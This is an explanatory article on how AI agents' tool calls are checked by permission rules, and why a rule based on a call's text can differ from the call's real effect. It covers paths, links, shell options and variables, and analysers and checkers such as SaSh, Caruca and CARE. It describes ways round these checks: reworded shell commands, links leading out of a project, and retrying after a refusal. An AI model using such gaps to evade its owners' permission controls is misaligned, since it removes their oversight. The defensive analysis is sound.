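# What a tool call does: specifying AI agents' actions when effects depend on context

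## Tool calls, permission rules and effects

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as reading files, running programs, searching the web or changing database records, and then uses the results in its next step. The model itself produces only text, and software called the harness turns some of that text into actions. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude-based coding agent, describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the layer around it that provides the tools and manages what the model sees.

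The model acts by issuing tool calls. A tool call is a short structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents, it has an identifier, the tool's name and an input object, which has to fit a schema that the developer supplied beforehand. A request to write a small settings file could look like this:

```json
{ "id": "call_1",
  "name": "write_file",
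  "input": { "path": "config/settings.json",
             "content": "{ \"theme\": \"dark\" }" } }
```

A request to change "config/settings.json" does not settle which file will change, because the path refers to different files depending on which folder the harness is working in. Someone who wants to control the agent can therefore write rules about the request, which is visible before anything happens, or about the resulting change, which may not be. The permission rules of current products apply mostly to the request.

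### From the model to the machine

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's application sends it the user's message and a list of tools. If the reply contains a tool call, the application extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the operation and returns the output with the call's identifier. The model then replies again, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call. In describing this loop, Anthropic notes that a larger job, such as restructuring a login module and updating its tests, can chain dozens of calls.

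The harness checks permissions after the model replies with a tool call and before the call runs. If the harness refuses the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. A refusal therefore blocks only that request, and the model may well make a different request with the same effect.

Calls to some tools never pass through the developer's harness. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the application receives the reply. The developer controls such a tool mainly by deciding whether to switch it on.

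If the harness instead runs the file write itself, its code makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux manual page *syscalls* defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". The harness first calls open with the path, and the kernel finds the file and returns a number, called a file descriptor, that refers to it. The harness then calls write with that number and the text. According to the manual page *open(2)*, the number still refers to the same file even if someone later removes the path or points it at a different file. The kernel therefore determines which file the path refers to when it opens the file, normally after the harness has checked the path against its rules.

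Many agents also have a tool that passes a line of text to a shell, a program that reads typed commands and starts other programs to carry them out. Claude Code's shell tool is named after Bash, a common shell. The argument of a shell call may be as short as "npm test", which runs a project's tests. The call doesn't show what those tests read, write or send over the network, because that depends on files in the project.

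When the tool belongs to a remote service, the request travels over a network instead. The Model Context Protocol (2026) is an open standard for such requests. Its version of July 28, 2026 requires the tool's name in a header of each web request, so that a gateway (a server that passes traffic along) can authorise the call without reading the arguments. The protocol keeps no session between calls, but a service can keep its own records. In an example from the protocol's draft specification, a service creates a shopping cart, returns an identifier for it, and looks up the cart's contents whenever a later call includes that identifier, so the call need not list them.

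State here means everything outside a call that helps determine its result, such as the contents of the cart, the folder in which the harness is working and the files a test suite depends on.

### What permission rules look like

Before it runs a call, a harness can require an approval, meaning permission for the action, which comes either from a person at that moment or from a rule that somebody wrote earlier. The rules usually sort calls into three lists. This is a shortened example from Docker's *Permissions*, part of the documentation for the company's agent software:

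```yaml
permissions:
  allow:
    - "read_file"
    - "shell:cmd=ls*"
  ask:
    - "write_file:path=/home/user/important/*"
  deny:
    - "shell:cmd=sudo*"
```

Each entry is a pattern that matches a tool's name, or its name and the text of an argument. The asterisk stands for any text. This agent may read files and run shell commands that begin with "ls", which lists a folder's contents. In the default mode, it needs a person's confirmation to write inside one folder. It may not run anything that begins with "sudo", the command for acting with administrator rights.

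Anthropic uses another notation for Claude Code, with the pattern in parentheses after the tool's name, as in `Bash(git log *)`. Claude Code also checks rules in a different order: deny, then ask, then allow, whereas Docker's software checks deny, then allow, then ask. In both, the first matching rule decides. If an owner allows all commands of git, the version-tracking program, but puts `git push`, which sends changes to a shared copy, on the ask list, Claude Code will prompt before each push, while Docker's software will push without a prompt.

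A person's answer to a permission prompt can become a rule. When Claude Code prompts about "npm test", the user can choose to stop prompts for commands that begin with those words, which saves an allow rule for future sessions anywhere in that repository. Users of recent versions may see few such prompts, because Anthropic has made auto mode the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place.

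The makers themselves warn against expecting much of these patterns. Anthropic cautions that a deny or ask rule for Bash "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the rule matches the text of the command and a differently worded command can start the same program. Docker tells users not to rely on permissions as a security boundary for untrusted agents. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people use through several chat channels, has a tool policy that sets which tools an agent has. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, the policy filters tools by name and "does not inspect side effects inside exec", where exec is the tool for shell commands. An owner who denies the three tools for changing files (write, edit and apply_patch) but leaves exec available might believe the agent is read-only, although it can still change files through shell commands. For a read-only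 agent, OpenClaw advises also denying the tools that run commands, unless a sandbox or some other boundary on the host enforces the restriction.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system enforces the limits, so they do not depend on the wording of a command. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* makes the sandbox responsible for restricting side effects. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* teach students to ask separately what an agent can touch and when it must stop for approval. The sandbox is the firmer way to limit what an agent can touch, but according to the slides, it is off by default in Claude Code. A sandbox also distinguishes effects mostly by where they occur, so if two projects are both inside the writable area, it allows writes to either one.

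### States, effects and two kinds of policy

To distinguish a request from its result, let s be the state before a call and c the call, with its tool name and arguments. Running c in s gives a new state, T(s, c).

Published work uses much the same form. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes running a tool with an argument as producing feedback and a new environment state. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, uses (S, A) → (S′, r), where A is the action and r is the outcome.

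An effect is what a call changes or discloses when it runs in a given state. For T(s, c) to capture disclosure, the state must include what people, services and the model have received so far. Otherwise, a call that only reads a private file would leave the state unchanged and seem to have no effect, even though the model has received the contents. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) divides an effect into an action (such as read, disclose, write or spend), the resource it concerns and, where they apply, the recipients and an amount. It contrasts effects with ordinary permissions: "a permission names an interface; an effect names a consequence".

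A call-based policy is a function of the call c alone, and its output, permit or forbid, is P(c). An effect-based policy is a function of the state s and T(s, c), and its output is E(s, T(s, c)). Suppose E permits some call c in one state, s₁, and forbids it in another, s₂.

E(s₁, T(s₁, c)) = permit, and E(s₂, T(s₂, c)) = forbid. P(c) has the same value in both states, so P disagrees with E in s₁ or in s₂.

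This argument does not depend on how P works. P could be a list of patterns or a very capable language model; as long as the call is its only input, it gives the wrong answer (by the standard of E) in at least one of the two states. A rule writer can choose which kind of error to make. Forbidding c everywhere blocks harmless actions, and permitting it everywhere allows some harmful ones.

Adding "ask" as a third answer lets a permission rule refer the decision to a person, which helps if the person knows the state s. The Model Context Protocol's draft specification recommends that applications show a tool's inputs to the user before making the call. But these inputs are part of the call c, which the rule already has, so the user has to learn s from somewhere else.

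*Cordon* (2026) makes a more general claim of the same form about an agent's whole history of observations, calls and results. If a checking mechanism cannot distinguish a valid history from one that violates a boundary using what it observes, it cannot reliably decide whether a side effect should become permanent or visible to outsiders. On this view, more information helps only when it distinguishes the two cases. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also defines the equivalence of actions taken through different interfaces relative to a particular state. Both actions must translate into the same standard description of an effect and produce the same security-relevant change in that state. Two actions with the same description may still produce different changes in another state.

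The argument does not establish how often agents meet such pairs of states, which is an empirical question. It also does not show that effect-based policies are better overall, because applying E before a call runs requires predicting T(s, c) or trying the call on a copy.

### One request in three states

The settings file shows how ordinary such cases are. A developer might have two projects, a shop and a blog, in neighbouring folders. The agent issues the same call each time, to write a given text to "config/settings.json". According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the operating system starts a path like this one from the program's working directory and, for an ordinary write, follows any symbolic links, which are file-system entries that redirect to another path.

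| State | Working directory | What is at config/settings.json | What the write changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | /work/shop | An ordinary file | The shop's settings |
| s₂ | /work/blog | An ordinary file | The blog's settings |
| s₃ | /work/shop | A link to /work/common/settings.json | The settings of every project that uses the common file |

Suppose the developer wants the agent to change only the shop's own files. This effect-based policy permits the call in s₁ and forbids it in s₂ and s₃. A rule based on the call's text, such as one that allows write_file for paths beginning with "config/", gives the same answer for all three rows.

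Writing out the full path, /work/shop/config/settings.json, would remove the dependence on the working directory but not on the link, because a call with the same full path changes different files in s₁ and s₃.

Some real harnesses account for this. When the requested path is itself a symbolic link, Claude Code's editing tools refuse the write and direct the model to the link's target, so with those tools the third row would end in a refusal. The check works because the harness looks at the disk before it answers, which makes the policy a function of c and part of s. A shell command that writes to the same path does not trigger this automatic refusal, and its outcome depends on where the path leads and on the permission mode.

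Besides the working directory and the link, the call doesn't specify whether a file already exists at that path, which determines whether the write creates a file or replaces one. It also doesn't specify what the old file contained, whether the harness has permission to change it, or which other programs will read the new version. Whether a mistake can be undone also depends on the state. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can go back, but the restore skips symbolic links and hard-linked files.

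## Relative paths, links and other names for the same thing

In the settings example, one path led to three different files. A single file can also have several paths, which is called aliasing, and a rule that protects the file under one path may not match the others. Both problems come from resolution, the process that turns a name into the object it refers to.

### How the kernel follows a path

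Linux resolves a path one component at a time, a component being the text between slashes. A path that begins with a slash starts from the program's root directory. Any other path starts from the program's working directory, which the program inherits from the process that started it and can change as it runs. The kernel looks up the first component there. If the component is a directory, the kernel looks up the next component inside it. If it is a symbolic link, the kernel resolves the path written in the link, starting from the directory that holds the link if that path is relative, and continues from the result. The component "." stands for the directory the kernel has reached, and ".." for its parent. The Linux man-pages give a limit of 40 links per path, so a loop of links ends in an error. The last component need not exist, since the program may be about to create it.

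Even an absolute path can refer to different files depending on which program uses it. Linux can give a program a different root directory or a private set of mounts. A mount attaches another file tree at a chosen path, which then stops referring to whatever was there before. A harness might check /work/shop/config/settings.json from outside a container (an isolated environment with its own file tree) and then run the command inside the container, where the same path may refer to a different file.

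A file is also separate from its names. Each file has an inode, a record that the file system identifies by number, and a hard link is a name that refers to that number. *symlink(7)*, the Linux manual page on links, says that a second hard link is indistinguishable from the original file and that changes to the file are the same whichever name a program uses. A symbolic link contains the text of another path, so unlike a hard link, it can refer to a directory, a file on another file system, or a path where nothing exists.

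When the last component of a path is a symbolic link, some operations act on the link and others act on its target. The command cat prints the target's contents, while rm removes the link and leaves the target alone. In the third state of the settings example, where config/settings.json is a link, writing to that path changes the common file, but deleting it with rm removes only the shop's link. A harness that resolved the link first and treated both requests as actions on the common file would handle the write correctly but misidentify what the deletion removes.

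### Two readings of ".."

Many programs simplify a path before they check it or use it, and they can do this on the text alone, without consulting the disk. Pike (2000), in *Lexical File Names in Plan 9*, sets out the rules of one such procedure, which he and his colleagues wrote for Plan 9, a Bell Labs operating system with Unix-like file names:

1. Reduce several slashes in a row to one.
2. Remove each ".".
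3. Remove each ".." together with the component before it.
4. Remove any ".." at the start of an absolute path.
5. Keep any ".." at the start of a relative path.

The third rule assumes that going into a folder and then up one level leads back to the starting point. With symbolic links on an ordinary Unix or Linux system, that can be false. Suppose that the shop's config folder contains a link to a folder of themes that all the projects share:

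```text
/work
├── common
│   ├── settings.json
│   └── themes
└── shop
    └── config
        ├── settings.json
        └── themes -> /work/common/themes
```

An agent working in /work/shop asks to write to "config/themes/../settings.json". Simplified as text, this is "config/settings.json", the shop's own file. The kernel goes a different way:

| Component | What the kernel finds | Where it has got to |
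|---|---|---|
| config | A directory | /work/shop/config |
| themes | A link to /work/common/themes | /work/common/themes |
| .. | The parent of the directory it has reached | /work/common |
| settings.json | An ordinary file | /work/common/settings.json |

If a harness simplified the path as text, found the result inside /work/shop and then passed the original path to the kernel, it would approve a change to one file and change another. Passing the simplified path instead would at least ensure that the check and the action applied to the same file, although the model might have meant the common file.

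Pike's example is a Unix machine where /home/rob and /home/ken were links to folders on separate disks, /n/bopp/v7/rob and /n/bopp/v6/ken. From /home/ken, the command `cd ../rob` failed because the parent of ken's real folder was /n/bopp/v6, which contained no folder called rob. The Korn shell partly hides this problem by recording how the user reached the current folder, so a similar command could succeed there. A program that tried to make the same move through the kernel would still fail, which Pike calls "a symptom of a diseased system, not a healthy shell". The same relative path can therefore take a shell's cd command and a program started from that shell to different places.

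Plan 9's developers changed the kernel to make the textual reading correct. They defined a directory's parent as the directory named by removing the last component of its name. For every open file and working directory, the kernel stores the absolute name the program used to reach it. Plan 9 has no symbolic links, but users can attach directories at other paths, and the kernel keeps a table of these attachments. If both disks are attached at /home, going up from /home/rob physically leads to /n/bopp/v7. The kernel then shortens the stored name to /home, finds a matching entry in the table and returns /home. A program that had reached the directory as /n/bopp/v7/rob would get /n/bopp/v7.

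This settles what ".." means, but it doesn't give each file a single name, because the stored name is whichever one the program used. Linux has also not adopted it. Pike recommended in 2000 that the Unix community try it, although Unix keeps its links on disk and the kernel has no complete table of them. Pike (2021) still thought the change "quite doable" in a mailing-list exchange with the Linux developer Theodore Ts'o, who agreed and said that Linux already had several of the pieces. The Linux man-pages of 2026 still describe a walk through the directories on disk, so a harness that simplifies paths as text on Linux can resolve them differently from the kernel.

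### Canonical paths and their limits

Canonicalisation means reducing a name to one standard form before checking it. For a path, this usually means resolving every link and every ".." on disk to get an absolute path that contains neither. A rule that compares canonical paths handles the themes example correctly, because the canonical form of the requested path is /work/common/settings.json.

To see what canonicalisation can't do, let R(n, s) be the object that the name n refers to in state s, and let K(n, s) be the standard form of n. Ideally, for any two names:

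K(n₁, s) = K(n₂, s) exactly when R(n₁, s) = R(n₂, s).

Simplifying paths as text makes two kinds of error. It gives "config/themes/../settings.json" and "config/settings.json" the same form, though they refer to different files, and it gives a single theme file two forms, one for the path through the link and one for the path through /work/common. Resolving them on disk removes the first kind of error, at least for one program at one moment, because two names with the same canonical path then lead to the same file.

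Hard links can still cause the second error. If config/settings.json were a hard link to the common file, both paths would already be canonical names for the same file. A rule that denies writes to /work/common/settings.json would not match the shop's path, but a rule that allows writes inside /work/shop would, even though the write would change every project's settings.

A harness can detect this by comparing both inode numbers and file systems, since inode numbers are not unique across file systems (*symlink(7)*). A control system can also attach its labels to inodes, as the research system FLOWSH does. This works well for a rule about one particular file but less well for a rule about a folder, since a file with names in two folders is inside both. Inodes are also unreliable for identifying a file by its role, because a program that replaces settings.json with a new file of the same name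 changes the inode but not the path.

File systems also differ on whether "src" and "SRC" are the same name. Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent, and according to its *Tool Permissions*, its rules ignore letter case by default. One example there allows edits to paths that begin with "src/", which on a case-sensitive file system also allows edits in a separate folder called SRC. If a deny rule is case-sensitive but the file system isn't, the rule misses the same path written with different capitalization. Zed also fixed a Windows bug that stopped project settings from loading when the saved path of a trusted folder differed from the current one only in letter case.

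A file that hasn't been created yet has no canonical path. A harness can resolve the nearest existing parent folder and append the rest of the path, but it has to handle a link to a missing file separately, because the link exists even though its target doesn't.

Looking up a path can itself have an effect. Anthropic warns that looking up a network path may contact another computer and, on Windows, may send it the user's credentials. Claude Code's file-reading tools therefore have a separate permission check for network paths. In recent versions, neither an allow rule nor the auto-mode classifier can skip the resulting prompt.

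Finally, a resolved path can go out of date. Pike concedes that even the names held in the Plan 9 kernel can become wrong when another machine renames or deletes folders on a shared file server. A canonical path can also become wrong if someone changes a link after the check. When Claude Code's file tools open an approved file, they confirm that the path still resolves to the approved location.

### How coding tools treat links

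When a path goes through a symbolic link, Claude Code checks both the path the model requested and the path it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both paths match, whereas a deny rule applies if either does. In Anthropic's example, the user allows reads in a project folder and denies reads in ~/.ssh, which holds login keys. Claude Code then blocks reads through a link in the project that leads to a private key, because the link's target fails the allow rule and matches the deny rule. When the rules treat the two paths differently, Claude Code therefore refuses or prompts the user. Checking both paths does not help with hard links, because the requested path and the resolved path are the same.

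The paths in the rules need resolving too. On macOS, /etc is a link to /private/etc, and since version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a deny rule for /etc also covers files that the model requests under /private/etc. In Claude Code's notation, a path from the root of the file system needs two leading slashes. With a single slash, the starting folder depends on where the rule is saved, so a rule against reading "/secrets/**" in a user's personal settings protects ~/.claude/secrets but not a project's own secrets folder. The pattern "src/**" covers only the src folder in the current directory in an allow rule, but covers a src folder at any depth below that directory in a deny rule.

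Claude Code's editing tools refuse a path that is itself a link, but they can write through a linked folder further up the path, as with a file in config/themes. If the file is outside the agent's working directories, Claude Code doesn't approve the write automatically in the mode that normally accepts edits. In auto mode, it asks the user unless an allow rule covers the write. The prompt names the path that the write resolves to, so the user sees a part of the state that the call leaves out. If the tools can't resolve a path, they refuse the operation.

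Shell commands are harder for file rules to cover. When a command changes directory and then sends output to a file, Claude Code prompts the user if it can't tell which directory the file's path starts from. Its file rules don't apply to a script that opens files itself, or to a folder search that doesn't name the files it reads. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for those cases.

Zed's agent used to follow links out of the project without asking. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27967* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, the agent's tools could read and edit files outside the project directory this way before version 0.225.9. This also bypassed the user's settings for private files and could expose sensitive data to the model. Zed's *Releases* (2026) dates the fixed version to February 25, 2026 and describes a new prompt for files whose links resolve outside the workspace.

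In *agent*, the code change that introduced this prompt, Brandt has the harness resolve both the requested path and the project's root folders before comparing them. If the target is outside those folders, the prompt shows where the link leads and accepts only a yes or no for that one call, so the answer can't become a standing rule. This prompt replaces the ordinary permission prompt and appears even if the user allows the tool by default. A deny rule still blocks the call without a prompt.

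Zed's new prompt appears only when a link leads outside the project, whereas Claude Code checks the link's target against all its file rules. *Tool Permissions* describes Zed's patterns as matching the file path and does not mention links. On that description, a link from one part of a project to another would not trigger the prompt, and a deny pattern written for the target's path would not match the link's path. Whether Zed prompts would then depend on which folder the developer had opened as the project. The link to the common themes leads outside the project if that folder is /work/shop, but stays inside if it is /work, in which case any separation between the shop and the common files has to come from other rules.

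### Names outside the file system

Web addresses also have aliases. Claude Code's rules for its web-fetching tool match the host name, the part of an address that identifies the server, and ignore letter case and a final dot, so "EXAMPLE.COM." is covered by a rule for "example.com". Zed's rules for fetching match the text of the whole address, so its example pattern for github.com matches any address that contains those characters, whichever server it leads to. Anthropic warns that a shell-command rule meant to limit the download program curl to addresses beginning "http://github.com/" misses the "https" form and addresses held in a variable.

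A redirect, in which a server answers a request with another address, is similar to a symbolic link. A harness can inspect a link on its own disk before it acts, but it generally has to contact a server to learn where a redirect leads. That first request may already disclose something, if only through the requested address. The harness can treat each redirect as a new request and check the new host name before following it.

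The names of commands and tools raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, "gci", "ls" and "dir" are aliases of the command Get-ChildItem, and Claude Code replaces common aliases with the full name before it matches a rule. But a rule that blocks helper agents from using the model "opus" matches that short name and not the model's full identifier.

With records in a database or an online service, the harness may have nothing to inspect. A customer system might accept a customer number, an email address or an old number from before two accounts were merged, all for the same record. A rule against changing customer 1042 works only if the harness can determine that the email address belongs to that customer, so the service has to return the same stable identifier for every name a record has. The rule also has to say where that identifier is valid, because a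 test database may also have a customer 1042, just as two file systems can use the same inode number. The lookup should use the same account as the action, since "my latest order" refers to different records for different users.

A shared identifier is enough for a rule about changing an object, but not for a rule about disclosing its contents. If the agent copies a private file, the copy has its own canonical path and inode number, which correctly identify it as a different file. But the copy contains the same private text, so a rule against disclosing that text has to track where the text has gone as well as which file it came from.

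## How arguments and settings change what a command does

Even when we know which file a path refers to, a command's effect on that file depends on the command's options, what is already on the disk, and settings that don't appear on the command line.

### Options and wildcards

The program `sort` normally reads lines of text and prints them in order without changing the user's files. With the option `-o` and a file name, it writes the result to that file and replaces whatever was there. GNU sort, the usual version on Linux, also has an option that names another program to run when compressing temporary files. If someone allows every command that begins with "sort", assuming that sorting only reads, the agent can also overwrite files and start programs.

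Options also interact with the state. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, use the deletion command rm as an example. Its two best-known options give four commands, and each behaves differently depending on what the path p leads to:

| Command | p is a file | p is a folder | Nothing exists at p |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm p | Deletes the file | Fails | Fails |
| rm -r p | Deletes the file | Deletes the folder and its contents | Fails |
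| rm -f p | Deletes the file | Fails | Succeeds, changes nothing |
| rm -rf p | Deletes the file | Deletes the folder and its contents | Succeeds, changes nothing |

The shell also rewrites parts of a line before it starts the command, a process called expansion. A build script for the web library htmx contains the line `rm -rf dist/*`. The shell replaces `dist/*` with the names it finds in the folder dist, and rm receives only the resulting list. The line is harmless while dist holds only generated files, but it would also delete original work saved there.

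A variable with the wrong value can do more damage. An old updater for Steam, Valve's game store, contained the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, where STEAMROOT should hold the path of Steam's own folder. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, traces how the variable could end up empty. The script worked out its folder from the path used to start it. If a user started it from inside that folder, giving only the file name, this step failed and stored nothing in STEAMROOT. The shell then expanded the argument to everything in the root directory, and rm deleted whatever the user had permission to delete, even though the line's text was the same as on machines where the updater worked properly.

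### Programs chosen by files and variables

Some commands run other commands. The build program make runs whatever the project's build file lists under the name it receives, so "make test" might run a few checks in one project and reset a database in another. An agent allowed to edit the build file can change what an approved "make test" does. Git can run a project's own scripts, called hooks, at set moments, such as just before it records a change. The command xargs takes another command as an argument and runs it on a list of items, so an agent allowed to run xargs can run nearly anything.

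The same command name can start different programs depending on PATH, an environment variable that holds a list of folders. Environment variables are named values that a program inherits from the process that starts it. When a command's name contains no slash and isn't one of the shell's own commands, functions or aliases, the shell searches the folders in PATH in order and runs the first program it finds with that name. If the harness and the developer's terminal have different values of PATH, "python" may start a different version in each. A project that puts its own tools folder first in the list can make "sort" run its own program instead of the system's.

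Other environment variables don't change which program runs, but they change how it behaves. LC_ALL can change the order in which sort arranges lines, and TMPDIR can change where it puts temporary files. All these variables are part of the state s and don't appear in the command's text.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A harness could collect much of the missing information by reading the build file, listing the folder and looking up PATH. But even a checker that could read the entire state couldn't predict everything a command would do.

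Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". Applied to programs, the theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does when it runs, not how it is written. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.

No program can tell, for every script, whether it will ever delete settings.json. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given calculation will finish. For any calculation that touches no files, we could write a script that runs it and then deletes settings.json. The script would delete the file exactly when the calculation finishes, so predicting the deletion would also tell us whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can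 do this for every calculation.

The theorem therefore rules out a predictor that handles every program, always answers and is always right, but correct predictions are still possible for particular commands. If we know the state, we can easily work out what `rm a.txt` will do. A checker can also answer questions with a time limit, such as whether a script deletes the file in its first thousand steps, by simulating those steps, though this may take about as much computation as running them.

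*Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), a set of lecture slides from Wellesley College, describes two ways to cope with the theorem. The first is a conservative approximation, which errs only in a chosen direction. A cautious permission check, for example, may warn about some deletions that would never happen, but it never misses one that would. The second is a restricted language in which people can't write the programs that cause the problem. A write_file call is highly restricted, since it contains only a path and some text, with no loops or further commands. Its effect is uncertain only because the state it acts on is uncertain. A general shell tool has no such restriction, since it can start any program on the machine.

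### Analysing shell scripts before they run

An analyser needs an exact definition of the shell language to predict what a script does. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) provides one, called Smoosh, for the shell defined by POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems. According to *ShellFuzzer* (2024), a paper on testing shells, a computer can execute this definition, and people can use it to find where real shells depart from the standard. Such a definition can determine how a line expands and which program starts, but not what rm or git does next, since those are separate programs.

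Researchers differ on how much they can usefully work out before a script runs. In *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues wanted to speed up scripts by running parts of them at the same time. They found that this often required knowing the current state of the shell and the file system, so their compiler works while the script runs. In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue that analysis before a script runs can go much further than it has, with monitoring during the run as a fallback. Lamprou and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, cite it as the source of Shseer, a static analyser, which examines code without running it.

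Shseer uses symbolic execution, in which each unknown value stands for all the values it could have. Where a command might succeed or fail, Shseer can follow both cases. For each command it uses a precondition, which is what must be true before the command runs, and a postcondition, which is what will be true afterwards. When Shseer follows the case where the folder lookup in the Steam script fails, it finds a deletion in the root directory and issues a warning.

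Lazarek and colleagues compare this with ShellCheck, a popular tool that looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text. They wrote two repairs of the Steam script that differ by one character. One deletes files only if the folder is not the root directory, and the other only if it is. ShellCheck neither recognised that the first was safe nor identified the mistake in the second. An analyser that tracks what the condition implies about the variable can tell the two apart.

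Lazarek and colleagues ran a much larger test of SaSh, a later analyser from an overlapping team, on 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. SaSh found 115 of the bugs when given 60 seconds per script, while ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42. SaSh didn't repeat its warnings about the bugs it had found once the scripts were fixed. The bug it missed was in a Debian installation script that printed a list of packages and then deleted a folder the user had named. SaSh could trace the deletion but couldn't determine that the user didn't want it. It also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes.

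These are strong results for finding bugs, but a permission check built on SaSh would need different defaults. To avoid too many warnings, SaSh assumes that commands succeed unless the script tests for failure, and it follows most open-ended loops for only three iterations. It also treats commands without a specification as having no effect, which is nearly the opposite of a conservative approximation. A harness that made the same assumption would allow an unfamiliar program to run because it had no specification.

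### Learning effects by running commands

Experts wrote SaSh's command specifications by hand, which is slow work when each command has many options and several versions. Caruca, the system that Lamprou and colleagues built, derives specifications by experiment:

1. A language model, GPT-4o in the published tests, reads a command's manual page or help text and writes a structured description of its options and arguments.
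2. Caruca generates commands that fit this description, with up to four options each, and pairs them with different file states. A path may lead to a file, an empty folder, a folder with something in it, or nothing.
3. It runs each pair in a sandbox that holds file changes in a separate layer, and it records the system calls.
4. It compares the files before and after, and turns the records into preconditions and postconditions.

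For `rm`, this produces 8,749,056 combinations. One resulting rule is that if `rm -rf` receives the path of an existing file or folder, nothing exists at that path afterwards and the command reports success. The language model describes only the syntax, so the statements about effects are based on what the commands did in the sandbox.

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's output with handwritten specifications for four existing analysis tools. Caruca was correct for 59 of 60 commands. The exception was git, which needs a populated repository that Caruca can't set up. In a few cases the experiments showed that the experts had made mistakes. For example, they had marked ps, the command that lists running programs, as depending only on its input. When Shseer used Caruca's specifications, it found the bug in each of 12 test scripts.

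Lamprou and colleagues collected 666,468 commands from shell scripts on GitHub and report that Caruca's experiments cover 97.78% of them, but only about 10% match a tested command exactly. The share rises to 18% if any two paths of the same kind and any two whole numbers count as equivalent, and to 94% if any two pieces of text do too. They acknowledge that the last step isn't valid for commands such as xargs, whose text argument is itself a command. If text counts as equivalent only for commands that print or filter it, the matches come to 236,048, or about 35%. Most of the remaining gain comes from treating text as equivalent for other commands too, an assumption that fails for the commands permission rules need to catch.

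The limit of four options matters little, since only nine of the collected commands had more. Other omissions matter more for agents. Caruca doesn't vary environment variables, so it can't discover effects that depend on them. Its file states don't include symbolic links, which leaves out the third state of the settings example. It can also test only the options that the language model has listed. The model described 116 of 120 commands perfectly, but for sort it left out three options, including the one that names a compression program. Without testing that option, Caruca can't discover that sort can start other programs.

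### Scoring a command before it runs

Agents often issue single commands that nobody has analysed, and a harness has to decide quickly how to handle them. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for such commands. It receives the command, the locations of the project and the user's home folder, and enough information about the disk to follow symbolic links. It doesn't receive the user's request or the agent's earlier steps.

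CARE first puts the command into a standard form and parses it. It then scores the type of command, the sensitivity of the paths, any match with 139 known risky patterns, and the structure of the line. Based on a weighted sum of these scores, it allows the command, blocks it or treats it as doubtful. CARE blocks a doubtful command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise passes it to a language model to judge.

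The main test set had 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. Most of the dangerous commands came from two public collections of attack tests, and most of the safe ones came from a collection of everyday shell commands. CARE detected 167 of the dangerous commands (75.91%) and wrongly blocked 3 of the safe ones (0.91%). A language model used alone to judge every command detected 67.27% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 11.25% of the safe ones. CARE consulted its own judge on only 23 commands, which reduced the number of safe commands it blocked from six to three without changing how many dangerous ones it detected.

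The version of CARE that uses no judge detected 75.91% of dangerous commands with the path score, which reflects where a command acts, and 52.73% without it. A more cautious threshold raised detection to 96.82%, but CARE then blocked 23.10% of safe commands.

Dangerous commands are much rarer in ordinary work than in this test set. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 1% of 10,000 commands are dangerous. CARE would stop about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands, but it would also block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes, despite its low error rate on safe commands.

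CARE performed worse on other collections. Liu and colleagues paired three outside sets of dangerous commands with equal numbers of harmless ones, some containing alarming words, and CARE wrongly blocked between 8.13% and 13.04% of the harmless ones. They also had a language model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a container. Without any check, 74.83% ran successfully, compared with 52.50% with CARE and 37.33% with CARE's judge switched off. In this test, then, the judge let through many commands that the fixed rules had flagged. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the same model had written the commands and judged them.

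Each command in the main test set has a single label, dangerous or safe, whatever the state. The results therefore measure how well CARE agrees with those labels, not whether it would treat the same command differently in two states that call for different answers. CARE also doesn't receive the contents of build files, so it has little basis for distinguishing a harmless "make test" from a destructive one.

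### Documented commands and the commands agents issue

Someone might try to avoid prediction by reviewing an agent's instructions in advance and allowing only the commands they contain. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tested how closely agents follow such instructions. They studied agent skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular tasks, from the public registry that supplies most of OpenClaw's skills. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 followed the instructions of 39 skills in a sandbox and issued 144 commands.

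| Relation to the skill's documentation | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared word for word | 2 | 1.4% |
| Reworded, with a documented type of effect | 92 | 63.9% |
| Type of effect absent from every code block | 50 | 34.7% |

The agent added options, combined and split steps, and inserted checks. A rule that allowed only the documented wording would have blocked 142 of the 144 commands, nearly all of which were part of ordinary installation work.

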